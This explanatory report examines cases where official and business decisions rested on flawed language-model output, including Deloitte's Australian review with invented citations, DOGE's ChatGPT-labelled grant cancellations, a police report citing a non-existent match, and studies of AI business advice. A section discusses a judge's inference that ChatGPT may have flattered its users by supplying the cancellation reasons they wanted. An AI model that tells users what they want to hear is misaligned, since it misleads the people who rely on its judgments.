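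In a letter of apology dated 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Six weeks earlier it had told the Department of Finance that staff had reviewed the AI output in accordance with their training and the firm's policies. If reviewers followed the procedure, as Deloitte first said, and still missed a book that does not exist, the procedure needs to change, but if they skipped it, the firm needs a way to stop reports from going out unreviewed.

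Published figures for the refund differ by a factor of three. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* puts it at $290,000 of the $440,000 fee. The official record shows that Rishniw asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and a department spokesperson confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000, or about US$63,000. The larger figure is probably the value of the whole contract, which Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) gives as US$290,000. The refund was about 22% of the fee.

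The sum reflected the payment schedule, not an estimate of harm. Rishniw argued that the last payment depended on a final report of professional quality, and that Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. In *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), the Australian Greens called for a full refund.

In December 2025 the partner responsible for the report was leaving Deloitte and the Department of Finance was checking the firm's other government work, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (amediadragon, 2025). Officials said they might seek further repayments if they found a breach of the supplier code of conduct. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) had described the September changes as "a small number of corrections".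 On 3 February 2026 the department replaced the corrected report with another corrected version.

### Other governments' documents

How firmly anyone can blame a language model varies from case to case. The table separates what the organisations admitted from what others inferred.

| Document | Errors reported | Who found or reported them | Role of AI | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US "Make America Healthy Again" report, May 2025 | Non-existent studies, muddled authors and journals | Journalists | Inferred from traces in links | New version within hours |
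| Deloitte for Australia's employment department, July 2025 | Non-existent books and articles, false court quotation | An academic and a journalist | Admitted | Two corrections, partial refund |
| Deloitte for Newfoundland and Labrador | Fake citations in a 526-page report | *The Independent*, a news outlet | Reported by the press | Corrected and reissued |
| Two ENISA threat reports, 2025 | 26 of 492 footnotes wrong in one of them | University researchers | Admitted | Agency acknowledged the errors |
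| South Africa's draft AI policy, April 2026 | At least 6 of 67 sources invented | A civil rights group and journalists | Inferred by the minister | Withdrawn |
| Education Scotland's curriculum papers, 2026 | About 20 references to works nobody can find | A university lecturer | Editing admitted, blame disputed | Corrected |

The American report set out the Trump administration's view of what is making children ill. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, called its errors "formatting issues", but formatting cannot explain a citation to a study that does not exist. According to iAfrica, the *Washington Post* found that the links in some references contained a text marker often taken as a sign of ChatGPT. This is fairly strong evidence that staff used a model, because a person typing a reference by hand would have no reason to add the marker, but it doesn't show how much else the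 model wrote.

Deloitte's other report, on the health workforce of Newfoundland and Labrador, made the news in November 2025, a few weeks after the Australian apology. iAfrica gives the fee as $1.2 million without naming the currency. That figure is only a rough guide, because iAfrica also appears to have confused US and Australian dollars when it reported the Australian refund. Bidders for government contracts in Canada must now disclose how they plan to use AI.

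Companies and governments use threat reports from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, to decide which attacks to prepare for. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a public university in Germany, found 26 faulty footnotes in one of these reports, about 5% of the total. Readers could not trace those 26 statements to their stated sources, though the statements themselves may still have been true.

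A modest spot check would have had a fair chance of exposing either this report or the South African policy. If someone had picked ten of the South African references at random and looked them up, the chance of hitting at least one of the six false ones would have been

1 − C(61, 10) / C(67, 10) ≈ 64%,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The same check on the ENISA report would have found at least one faulty footnote about 42% of the time.

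South Africa's minister, Solly Malatsi, promised "consequence management" for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance. iAfrica describes his decision to withdraw the policy as the first time a government formally withdrew an official document because of AI hallucinations. KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in June 2026. Withdrawal is a stronger remedy than correction, which can replace the false references and leave every sentence as it was. Someone who has to reissue a withdrawn policy has a reason to ask whether each claim belongs in it. Withdrawal was also fairly easy for South Africa because the policy was still a draft.

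### Education Scotland's disputed papers

Education Scotland, the national agency in charge of the school curriculum, published a series of evidence papers for a reform that schools will adopt from August 2028. Education Scotland's *The Curriculum Improvement Cycle* lists them among the material that informed the work. In April 2026 Brodie Runciman, who trains teachers at the University of Edinburgh, told officials that about 20 of the references appeared to be fabricated. One was a 2025 publication called *Drama for Change*, by an author named only as Francis.

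HeadTopics' *Education Scotland AI Fabricated Sources Curriculum Error* gives this account. HeadTopics condenses other outlets' stories, and its version should be read with some caution. It says the 2025 date was impossible because that year had not yet arrived, but Runciman raised the matter in 2026.

The agency corrected the papers and added a note that it had used AI to edit the text. HeadTopics' *Education Scotland AI Errors Spark Curriculum Reform Crisis* reports that the agency denies the tool caused the errors, but the site's *Education Scotland Faces Backlash Over AI Curriculum And Error-Plagued Papers* reports that it declined to say whether AI was the main cause. Runciman believes that a model probably generated content rather than just polishing it, because the false references were part of the core evidence.

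The agency's denial could be true. People garbled references before language models existed, and an author can copy a bad citation from someone else's bibliography. But about 20 works that nobody can find are hard to explain as typing mistakes. Attributing the errors to "editing" does not rule out a model, since Deloitte also described its use of AI on the citations as a publishing task. Education Scotland could largely settle the question by releasing the drafts from before the editing. If they already contained the false references, the editing did not create them, although an author might still have used a model earlier.

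The papers also contained factual errors. One stated that more than 200,000 pupils had studied physical education for the Higher, an exam usually taken at 16 or 17. Fewer than 150,000 pupils sat Scotland's three main levels of school exam that summer, in all subjects combined. Another paper placed the Last Supper on a Friday.

When Runciman first complained, the Scottish Government referred the matter back to the agency, and the matter drew little public attention until newspapers reported it in November. The executive of the NASUWT teaching union then called for a later timetable and an investigation, as HeadTopics' *NASUWT Demands Halt to SNP Curriculum Reform Following AI Errors* reports. On 27 November, the day the executive met, the Scottish Government's *OECD to advise on curriculum implementation* announced a short review by the OECD. The review will cover how Education Scotland developed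 the new curriculum materials, but the announcement does not mention the references. The OECD is due to report in time for the government to settle the framework before the August 2027 school term.

Because these references are false, teachers who want to know why the drama curriculum changed have one fewer reason they can check. But the false references do not show that the curriculum is bad. The government can fairly reply that it does not rest on these papers alone, since more than 1,500 teachers and other experts helped to write the draft materials.

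### Whether the findings stand

Organisations caught citing invented sources usually say their conclusions are unaffected. The September edition of Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) says the corrections "in no way impact" its content, findings or recommendations. A spokesman for the employment department agreed that the substance of the review remained, and the department continued to stand by the findings.

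Parts of the report support this defence. Many of its footnotes cite legislation, published statistics, interview records and documents on file, and the department's checker accepted most of them. Deloitte's team also examined the computer code, and a false footnote about legal theory does not change how that code treats a jobseeker who misses an appointment.

Discarding the whole report could also have hurt the people it was about. The Australian Greens said Deloitte found "substantial issues" with the penalty system and could not assure the government that it complied with the law. Officials suspended benefit payments nearly 350,000 times in the first quarter of 2025, affecting more than 280,000 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, separately found that the system had unlawfully cancelled more than 1,000 people's payments over two years. Someone who wanted to keep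 the system unchanged could have cited the invented books to justify ignoring a warning that other evidence supported.

The objection to the defence is that readers use references to test findings. If a citation is false, the claim may still be true, but the reader has only the author's word for it. A critic quoted in *Deloitte AI report* (2025) went further, arguing that nobody could trust recommendations built on a flawed, non-expert method that the firm did not disclose at first. Rishniw, whose department accepted the findings, also told Deloitte that the errors could undermine the credibility of its analysis.

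Deloitte's corrections show how little some of the references had contributed to the report. The firm sent the department a list of replacements on the day the journalist's questions arrived. Six of the listed footnotes had cited the invented Crawford book, with various page numbers. Deloitte replaced all six with the same real chapter, by Crawford and two colleagues, without page numbers. It replaced an invented article about social security and the regulation of behaviour with a real one by the same author about the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office, and added a second article by other people.

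If an author can replace a source with one on a different subject without changing the sentence it supports, the sentence was never based on that source. This helps Deloitte in one way, because the invented works do not invalidate findings that never depended on them. But it also undermines the report's claim to scholarship. The original version of Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) cited the Crawford book in the footnote supporting its claim that the team had reviewed academic literature.

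A fairer test is to delete each false reference and every statement that depends on it alone, then see which recommendations still have support. A finding that the system's code departs from the law would stand if the code and the statute both show it. Legal reasoning that relies on an invented quotation from a judge would have to be argued again from real cases. A general assurance that nothing has changed does not show that anyone has carried out this test.

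Who applies the test also matters. Deloitte called its re-examination of the report an "independent review", but the firm's own chief risk officer directed it. The further corrections of February 2026 suggest the review missed something.

Correcting the footnotes does not address the critic's other complaint, that a model had done core analysis, by which he evidently meant examining the code. The department, as the client, had approved that use and ran the tool on its own systems, so from its point of view the use was neither secret nor improper. An academic could search for a cited book and discover that it did not exist, but outsiders cannot check the analysis for mistakes because they are not allowed to see the code.

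### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Peer review, in which other specialists read a manuscript before a journal accepts it, does not reliably stop invented sources either. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* describes an editorial that cited non-existent papers under the names of real scholars. One of those scholars, Michigan State researcher Brendan Cantwell, confirmed that he had not written the article credited to him. The editorial also credited real papers to the wrong authors. Deloitte's report contained both kinds of error too.

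In *Five articles with fake references found in the British Educational Research Journal*, Vainker reports three fake references in a single 2024 paper. He blames AI writing and careless peer review, though the use of AI is his inference. For officials checking a source, finding that the article exists is therefore not enough, because its own references may be fake. A model connected to a search engine can also find the article and repeat its claims.

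The government cases were easy to expose because all the documents were public and most dealt with subjects on which specialists already had strong views. Many of the false citations also named living academics, who could say at once that they had not written the cited work. An internal briefing for a minister has none of these protections, because few people read it, those who do are busy, and an academic such as Crawford would never learn that it cited her.

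Invented sources are also easier to expose than misused ones. A journalist can settle whether a book exists by emailing its supposed author. To show that a report misuses a real book, she has to establish what the book means, which can be disputed, as the exchange over Carney's article illustrates. The known cases therefore probably overstate invented sources' share of the problem, and we can learn little from them about misused ones.

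The number of scandals does not show how common invented sources are, because it also depends on how often outsiders check references. Suppose governments publish 10,000 reports. If 200 of them (2%) contain an invented source and outsiders check the references in one report in 50, about four cases would come to light. About four would also come to light if only 20 reports (0.2%) contained an invented source and outsiders checked one in five. To tell the two situations apart, someone would have to draw reports at random, including unpublished ones, and look up every reference.

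## Grants, contracts and police decisions based on a model's answers

People may never see the label they were given in an internal spreadsheet, even when it decides their case, so it is harder to challenge than a false citation in a published report, which anyone can look up. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants to scholars, writers, museums and research groups, worth over $100 million in all. An official had used ChatGPT to find grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The government disclosed this only after grant holders sued and a judge ordered it to produce more documents.

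The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that Congress created in 1965 to support work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. The fullest account is Judge Colleen McMahon’s ruling in the case, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (May 2026), which draws on the officials’ emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

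### From a spreadsheet to a list of cancellations

NEH normally awards grants slowly. Outside experts review each application, staff make a recommendation, a council made up mostly of private citizens considers it, and the chairperson decides. The agency almost never cancels a grant after awarding it. Adam Wolfson, a senior official with about two decades at NEH, could remember only "a couple" of cancellations, and the examples he recalled involved recipients who had broken the grant terms.

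In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated the connection of each grant awarded since January 2021 to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable, but cancelled none. On 12 March they began working with Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office Trump had set up to cut spending. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had previous experience in government or in judging humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

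Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters (about 20 words), beginning with yes or no and adding a brief explanation. He did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications, the staff's assessments or the projects' websites.

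Fox pasted the explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and merged them with the staff ratings to make the final lists. He later called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". But neither he nor the government could name one case in which he had read an explanation, disagreed with it and kept the grant.

Nobody told Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, that the explanations came from ChatGPT, but he could see that some of them made no sense. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that projects should keep their money where the rationale showed no DEI component. He added that the decision was Fox's, although Congress had given the chairperson authority over the grants. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. The usual calculation of how many errors get past review assumes that a reviewer who catches a mistake can stop it, but McDonald caught several and could not stop any of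 them.

DOGE wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside NEH. One version, dated 1 April, cited the agency's priorities and the President's agenda. It did not mention DEI, ChatGPT or the rationale for the individual grant, so a recipient who wanted to object had no specific reason to dispute.

### What was wrong with the question

The first fault was that the prompt did not define DEI. One cancelled project was a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes. ChatGPT answered yes, summarised the project and added "#DEI". It gave no reason, and its answer, at about 180 characters, exceeded the length limit. The label was wrong, because no ordinary definition of DEI covers municipal plastics policy.

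Other labels were wrong only under some definitions. ChatGPT answered yes for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans in the years after the Civil War, because the event had affected Black civil rights. McDonald disagreed with the label, but Fox defended it, testifying that the film was "focused on a singular race". Without an agreed definition, nobody can say which of them was right or calculate an error rate for the whole exercise.

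A model given a vague criterion may apply a distinction that the user could not lawfully have written down. ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans and no for a reading programme for veterans and other residents of West Texas. The reason it gave for the no was that the programme focused on veterans, but both projects did. McMahon concluded that the only relevant difference was ethnicity, which officials can almost never use as a test under the US Constitution.

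The second fault was that ChatGPT lacked the context of a full application, which would have shown what the money was for. A whaling museum wanted to design displays for a new pavilion with a full-size whale skeleton. Its description promised visitors an "inclusive" experience, and ChatGPT cited that word as its reason for answering yes. It also answered yes for a plan to digitise old medical books with movable paper flaps, because the project would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts". Applicants had good reason to use such language, because Congress had told NEH to pay particular regard to scholars and institutions that had been underrepresented.

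Reading 1,000 applications at half an hour each would have kept two people busy for more than six weeks, and Trump had given agencies 30 days for their reviews. But much of the missing context was already in the spreadsheet. NEH's staff knew the programme and had marked these grants as unrelated to DEI. Fox could have opened the file for each grant on which the staff and ChatGPT disagreed.

The third fault was that the question's wording made a yes likely. Almost any work of history relates "at all" to some group of people, and almost any museum hopes to reach more visitors. Fox also allowed only a yes or a no, with no option such as "cannot tell from the description". A stricter question would have asked whether the project's main purpose was to promote a stated set of policies.

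The choice of grants made this worse. When experts have already cleared a group of cases, few of them should meet the criterion, so even a moderate rate of false alarms will produce more wrong flags than correct ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 cleared grants really did concern DEI, and that the model flagged 90% of those and 30% of the rest. It would flag 45 grants correctly and 285 wrongly, so 86% of its flags would be wrong. Even with half as many false alarms, about three-quarters would be wrong. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever someone uses a loose test to look for more cases among those that specialists have already cleared.

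### Whether ChatGPT supplied the reasons its user wanted

McMahon also wrote that it "would hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and had produced rationales to satisfy them. She thought the lack of reasoning in so many of the answers supported this explanation.

This is an untested inference from the answers. It is plausible because models tend to agree with their users. But Fox told the model to respond factually and did not mention cancelling anything. ChatGPT also answered no for some projects, including the one in West Texas. If Fox sent each description in a separate conversation, the model may have had no earlier requests to draw on. The words "at all" could also explain many of the weak yeses without any tendency to agree with the user.

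Submitting the same descriptions twice, once with Fox's question and once asking whether the project was unrelated to DEI, could help separate these explanations. If the model answered yes both times for the same grant, its answers would depend more on the wording of the question than on the description. The legal outcome did not depend on which explanation was right, because McMahon held the government responsible for the answers whatever had produced them.

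### The government's defence and the ruling

The government argued that the cancellations were a lawful way to carry out the President's orders and cut spending. It also suggested, in McMahon's account, that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this, writing that ChatGPT was "the Government’s chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She compared the government to a lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases and blames the software. Once officials adopt a model's classifications as part of an official act, they are the government's own classifications for constitutional purposes.

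The government's stronger argument was that Fox made the decisions himself and used ChatGPT only to bring out context. This would not have helped its case, because it would mean that Fox himself sorted grants by viewpoint and ethnicity.

The case nearly went ahead without any evidence about ChatGPT. When a US court reviews an agency's decision, it examines the administrative record, which is the material the agency considered. The government first produced 27 documents, all from NEH, and none mentioned the selection criteria, the keyword searches or any AI tool. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this could not be the whole record. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the use of ChatGPT. McMahon found that the government had not searched in good faith and that the court had received false assurances that the first record was complete.

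The extra documents affected the result. Early in the case, before the government had disclosed DOGE's role in any detail, McMahon thought the grant holders had not shown that they were likely to win their claim that DOGE had acted without authority. After seeing the full record, she ruled for them on it.

She ruled against the government on three grounds. The cancellations violated the First Amendment because officials had targeted grants for their perceived viewpoint and their association with the Biden administration. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because officials had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. And DOGE had no legal authority to cancel NEH grants. ChatGPT's explanations became evidence against the government on the second ground, because hundreds of them gave a project's focus on a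 particular race, sex or other protected trait as the only reason for the label.

McMahon did not rule that using a language model to sort cases is unlawful, or that a high error rate would make it unlawful. The grant holders also claimed that the cancellations were arbitrary because nobody had considered the grants individually. That claim would have put the quality of the sorting directly in question, but she did not decide it because it would not have changed the remedy.

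She declared the cancellations void, ordered the government to notify everyone affected and barred it from cancelling the grants again on the same grounds. She did not order immediate payment, and grant holders may have to bring a separate case in another court to enforce it. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reported on the day of the ruling that it was not clear whether the government would appeal.

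Even a complete victory would have come late for some grant recipients. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, won $60,000 to write a book about a temple theft and the trade in antiquities. She says NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job to write it. DOGE cancelled the grant four weeks before it was due to start, and the court ruled a week after the grant period would have ended.

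### Would accurate labels have saved the grants?

The absurd labels probably account for only a small part of the harm, though they drew the most attention. The process marked 1,057 grants as DEI, but not all of these were ChatGPT's mistakes, because some labels were defensible and the final lists also drew on the staff's ratings. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists for cancellation, so roughly 420 lost their funding without a DEI label. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

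DOGE could therefore cancel a grant because ChatGPT had linked it to DEI, but a finding of no link did little to protect it. If the model had correctly labelled the plastics history as unrelated to DEI, DOGE would probably have cancelled it anyway as a Biden-era grant. An accurate label would have mattered only for a project that DOGE would otherwise have kept. Most of the grants it kept were for archives, such as the papers of George Washington, so a wrong label may have mattered for similar projects. For example, ChatGPT had flagged a plan to preserve recordings of Boston Pops concerts on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity.

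In other cases the officials agreed with the model. ChatGPT flagged a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis had forced into slave labour, and Fox testified that the label was right because the film amplified marginalised female voices. A more accurate model would not have helped the film-maker, because it would have followed Fox's policy more closely. McMahon made the same point about the whole case, writing that "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct".

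The model still mattered. DOGE could have cancelled the grants using only its keyword searches, but then it would have had no individual reasons to show McDonald. ChatGPT let DOGE produce a sentence for each grant with almost no effort. The list looked as though someone had considered every project on it, although nobody at DOGE had read any of the applications.

### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

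DOGE also used language models in 2025 to look for contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to former members of the armed forces. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care, wrote a program to label inessential contracts "munchable". ProPublica obtained the model's instructions and the results. Brandon Roberts, a ProPublica journalist, told the investigative journalism network GIJN that the instructions were long, confusing and full of ambiguities.

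Lavingia's criterion was more specific than Fox's, and told the model to mark anything that was not "directly supporting patient care". ProPublica reported that the model marked a contract for internet service, which the department plainly needs. The label may have been right on a literal reading, because an internet connection supports patients only indirectly. The fault was in the rule, which treated indirect support as waste. ProPublica also found that the instructions conflicted with each other, and that neither Lavingia nor the model had enough information about the department's work to make such judgments. Lavingia has admitted that there were mistakes.

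The model also got plain facts wrong about the contracts' values. According to ProPublica's account, which Truthout republished, the program valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, or more than $34 billion in total. Some were worth as little as $35,000, nearly a thousand times less. Anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the same figure more than a thousand times in a row. The error could have misled an official who relied on it, because an inflated value makes cancelling a contract appear to save more money.

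Lavingia told ProPublica that he only handed over a list, with the munchable contracts at the top, and that nobody cancelled a contract "without human review". That may be true, but VA employees said the process was so opaque that they could not see who made the final decisions. Reviewers given a list already sorted into essential and inessential contracts may also rely on the labels more than on the contracts themselves.

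No one can therefore say how much harm the program's mistakes did. ProPublica reported that Democratic members of the Senate's veterans' committee counted 655 cancelled contracts, while the department's own lists had dozens fewer and contained significant errors. Some of the 655 may have been wasteful, and officials may have ended others for reasons unrelated to the program. Finding out would require matching each cancelled contract to its label and to the decision-maker's reasons. The NEH grant holders obtained this kind of evidence by suing. Two senators asked the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to investigate the cancellations and their effect on veterans, according to ProPublica.

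### A football match that never took place

West Midlands Police, in England, relied on a false claim from a model. In October 2025 the force was preparing for a match between Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. It argued for keeping the visiting supporters out in a written report to the city's safety advisory group, which advises on large public events. The police wrote that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

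One interviewee from the force told inspectors that the claim came from a search using Microsoft's Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination", according to *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* by Sir Andy Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary.

On 16 October, after hearing from the police in person, the advisory group recommended giving Maccabi's supporters no tickets. Cooke reviewed a recording of that briefing and found that it did not contain the errors in the written report, which the police prepared for a further meeting on 24 October. The invented match therefore cannot have been part of the case that the group heard before it first recommended the ban. OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, draws too direct a link when it attributes the ban to the false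 information in the report.

It could still have helped to keep the ban in place. The second meeting followed heavy public criticism, and the group's chair had promised that the group would use the report to consider the matter afresh. Cooke also thought the errors would have been in the commanders' minds when they settled on their recommendation. The invented match could have been among those errors only if someone had already run the Copilot search, and he gives no date for the search.

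The report would have been misleading even without the match. Cooke listed seven other inaccurate or exaggerated statements and did not trace any of them to AI. The police wrote that the Netherlands had deployed 5,000 officers when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors the number was 1,200. The police also wrote that Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river. The Dutch police knew of one person who had ended up in the water, a Maccabi supporter whom members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown into a canal.

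Cooke's preliminary conclusion was that the force had suffered from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. He found no evidence that antisemitism had played a part. Officers had already overstated their case, and the invented match added to it. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the police cited the match as an example when they warned of violence by Maccabi supporters. People convinced of that danger had little reason to question the example.

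The force had staff whose job was to check such material, but some of the report did not go through its intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare it. A quick check of West Ham's past results would have revealed the false match.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, repeatedly told Parliament that the force had not used AI. According to PC Gamer, he first blamed a Google search, then wrote to the parliamentary committee that he had just learned the match came from Copilot. The force apologised and suspended the tool. Guildford's letter suggests that the force's leaders did not know where the match had come from until more than two months after the report, while preparing their response to the inspectors.

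## Model advice and automated action in companies

West Midlands Police eventually had to explain the invented football match to Parliament and to inspectors, but companies seldom have to explain bad decisions to outsiders. Most of the evidence on model errors in business therefore comes from experiments. An error can cost a company money when a manager follows bad advice or when a program acts on its own output before anyone has read it.

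### Executives forecasting a share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, compared the effect of consulting ChatGPT with that of talking to colleagues. Nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of Nvidia, which makes AI chips and whose shares had risen steeply. According to Dataconomy (2025), each first made a private forecast for one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to their peers.

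The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their old ones. Those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate.

The researchers had everyone's first forecast, so they could tell that the ChatGPT group had got worse, rather than improving less than the others. But they tested only one share, Nvidia, and the same executives' optimism might have proved accurate in a month when its price jumped. Participants also consulted either ChatGPT or colleagues, whereas a manager at work can ask the model first and then take its answer to a meeting.

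The way models forecast may explain part of the result. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), the finance professor Clifton Green reported that models asked to rank shares by expected return rely heavily on past returns. A share that has just soared, as Nvidia's had, would therefore get a high forecast. Better instructions reduced this bias only modestly. The models also showed knowledge of such biases, so a manager can't assume that a model that explains overconfidence well will make forecasts free of it.

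### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

A trial in Kenya measured how AI advice affected sales and profits. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' own account in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, says they recruited 640 owners of small businesses, including food sellers, farms and car washes. From May to November 2023, half could send questions over WhatsApp to GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to act as a Kenyan business adviser. The other half received an online training guide. Four-fifths of the owners had never used generative AI before.

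The published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. A company that ran the same trial and looked only at the average would have concluded that the tool was harmless.

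The two groups asked similar questions and received similar answers, which combined generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, with ideas suited to each owner's business. The weaker owners were more likely to act on the generic suggestions. Suppose a shopkeeper buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100. If she cuts the price by 10%, her profit per item falls from 20 shillings to 10, so the lower price has to double her sales to keep her total profit the same.

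The stronger owners chose suggestions that fitted their circumstances. A cybercafé owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

Earlier research often found that AI helped the weakest workers most, but it mainly covered narrow tasks such as writing an email, where the user can use the output largely unchanged. With business advice, the user has to choose which suggestions to follow, and the people who most need the advice may be the worst at choosing. A newer model with access to the shop's accounts might detect that a price cut would eliminate its profit. The researchers recommend giving the model such information, but they did not test this.

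### Advice that would suit any company

The price cut shows how advice can fail without containing a false sentence. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, looked for the same problem in corporate strategy. They described companies facing seven common dilemmas and had models choose between two options for each. Whatever the company's situation, the models mostly chose to offer something distinctive rather than compete on price, to use technology to assist workers rather than replace them, and to put long-term goals ahead of short-term ones.

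*Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study that covered seven models and 15,000 simulations. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often did not change the models' preference. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options, which is safe advice but doesn't help a manager who can pursue only one.

The researchers measured how similar the recommendations were, not what happened to companies that followed them. Long-term planning may be the better choice for most firms. Human consultants also follow fashions, and nobody can say whether the models are worse without giving the consultants the same cases. But a recommendation that stays the same when the facts change cannot be based on those facts. A company with six weeks of cash left has to put the short term first. Its manager may not notice that the advice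 is generic, because the answer will include her company's name, products and market.

A model's advice can also be based on mistaking a correlation for a cause. Suppose a retailer finds that customers who use its app spend twice as much as those who don't, and asks a model how to raise sales. The model suggests a campaign to get everyone to install the app. But loyal customers may be more likely to install it in the first place, and if so, the campaign will change little. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that models asked for practical recommendations may leave out such limits of the evidence, so the user has to judge whether it supports the plan.

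### A takeover plan from ChatGPT

One case of a chief executive acting on a model's advice is unusually well documented because it went to trial. In 2021 Krafton, a South Korean games company, paid $500 million for Unknown Worlds, the American studio behind *Subnautica*, and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control, and Krafton could fire them only for serious misconduct.

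In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, the judge (Will, 2026) described events before a Krafton studio's planned release of a sequel in 2025. Krafton's finance team predicted that the release would trigger a payment of about $192 million, and the chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover". A colleague warned him that firing the studio's leaders, even with good cause, would probably not cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which answered that the payment would be difficult to cancel.

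Both warnings were sound, but Kim went on to ask what to do if the two sides could not agree on a deal. ChatGPT advised Krafton to present the dispute to fans as a matter of quality, lock down the rights to publish the game and prepare a legal defence. Krafton followed most of this advice over the next month. It posted a message on the studio's websites that falsely said the founders were considering an invitation to lead the project, and it blocked the studio from releasing the game. It also fired the three leaders.

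In March 2026 Will ruled that Krafton had broken the contract, reinstated Gill, and gave the studio extra time to earn the payment. The Next Web's *Krafton agrees to pay Subnautica 2 bonuses* (2026) reports that Krafton settled the dispute that summer and agreed to pay bonuses to all the studio's staff, while Gill agreed to step down.

Kim wanted to avoid the payment before he consulted ChatGPT, so the program did not cause the dispute. An aggressive human adviser might have given him a similar plan, and ChatGPT's plan included seeking outside advice. But within days of his colleague's warning, ChatGPT gave him a detailed way forward, in response to a question worded as if Krafton would keep fighting. Its earlier answer, that the payment would be hard to cancel, was more useful, but nothing required Kim to go back to it.

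### Accuracy in financial and spreadsheet work

Managers also use models for the analysis behind a decision, where answers are more often clearly right or wrong. Accuracy varies widely with the task and the model. In *FormaFin* (2026), models answered 2,527 questions about financial clauses, and their accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 97.0%. The top score was lower on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, which tests an analyst's core tasks. In June 2026, the top model scored 57.86% with credit for partly correct answers, and no model reached 46% when every part of an answer had to be right.

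Newer agents can build entire financial spreadsheets. In *MBABench-2.0* (October 2026), the best agent got the final figures right on 59% of the harder tasks. The workbooks were usually complete and well organised even when the numbers were wrong, so a manager could not tell from a workbook's appearance whether its figures were right.

Stronger and weaker agents made errors for different reasons. Among the Claude and GPT agents, the strongest group, 85% of the faulty attempts came from misreading the task or poor professional judgment, such as ignoring a convention that any expert would follow. Only 13% came from faults in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For the other agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents had largely stopped making mechanical mistakes, but they misread and misjudged tasks about as often as before.

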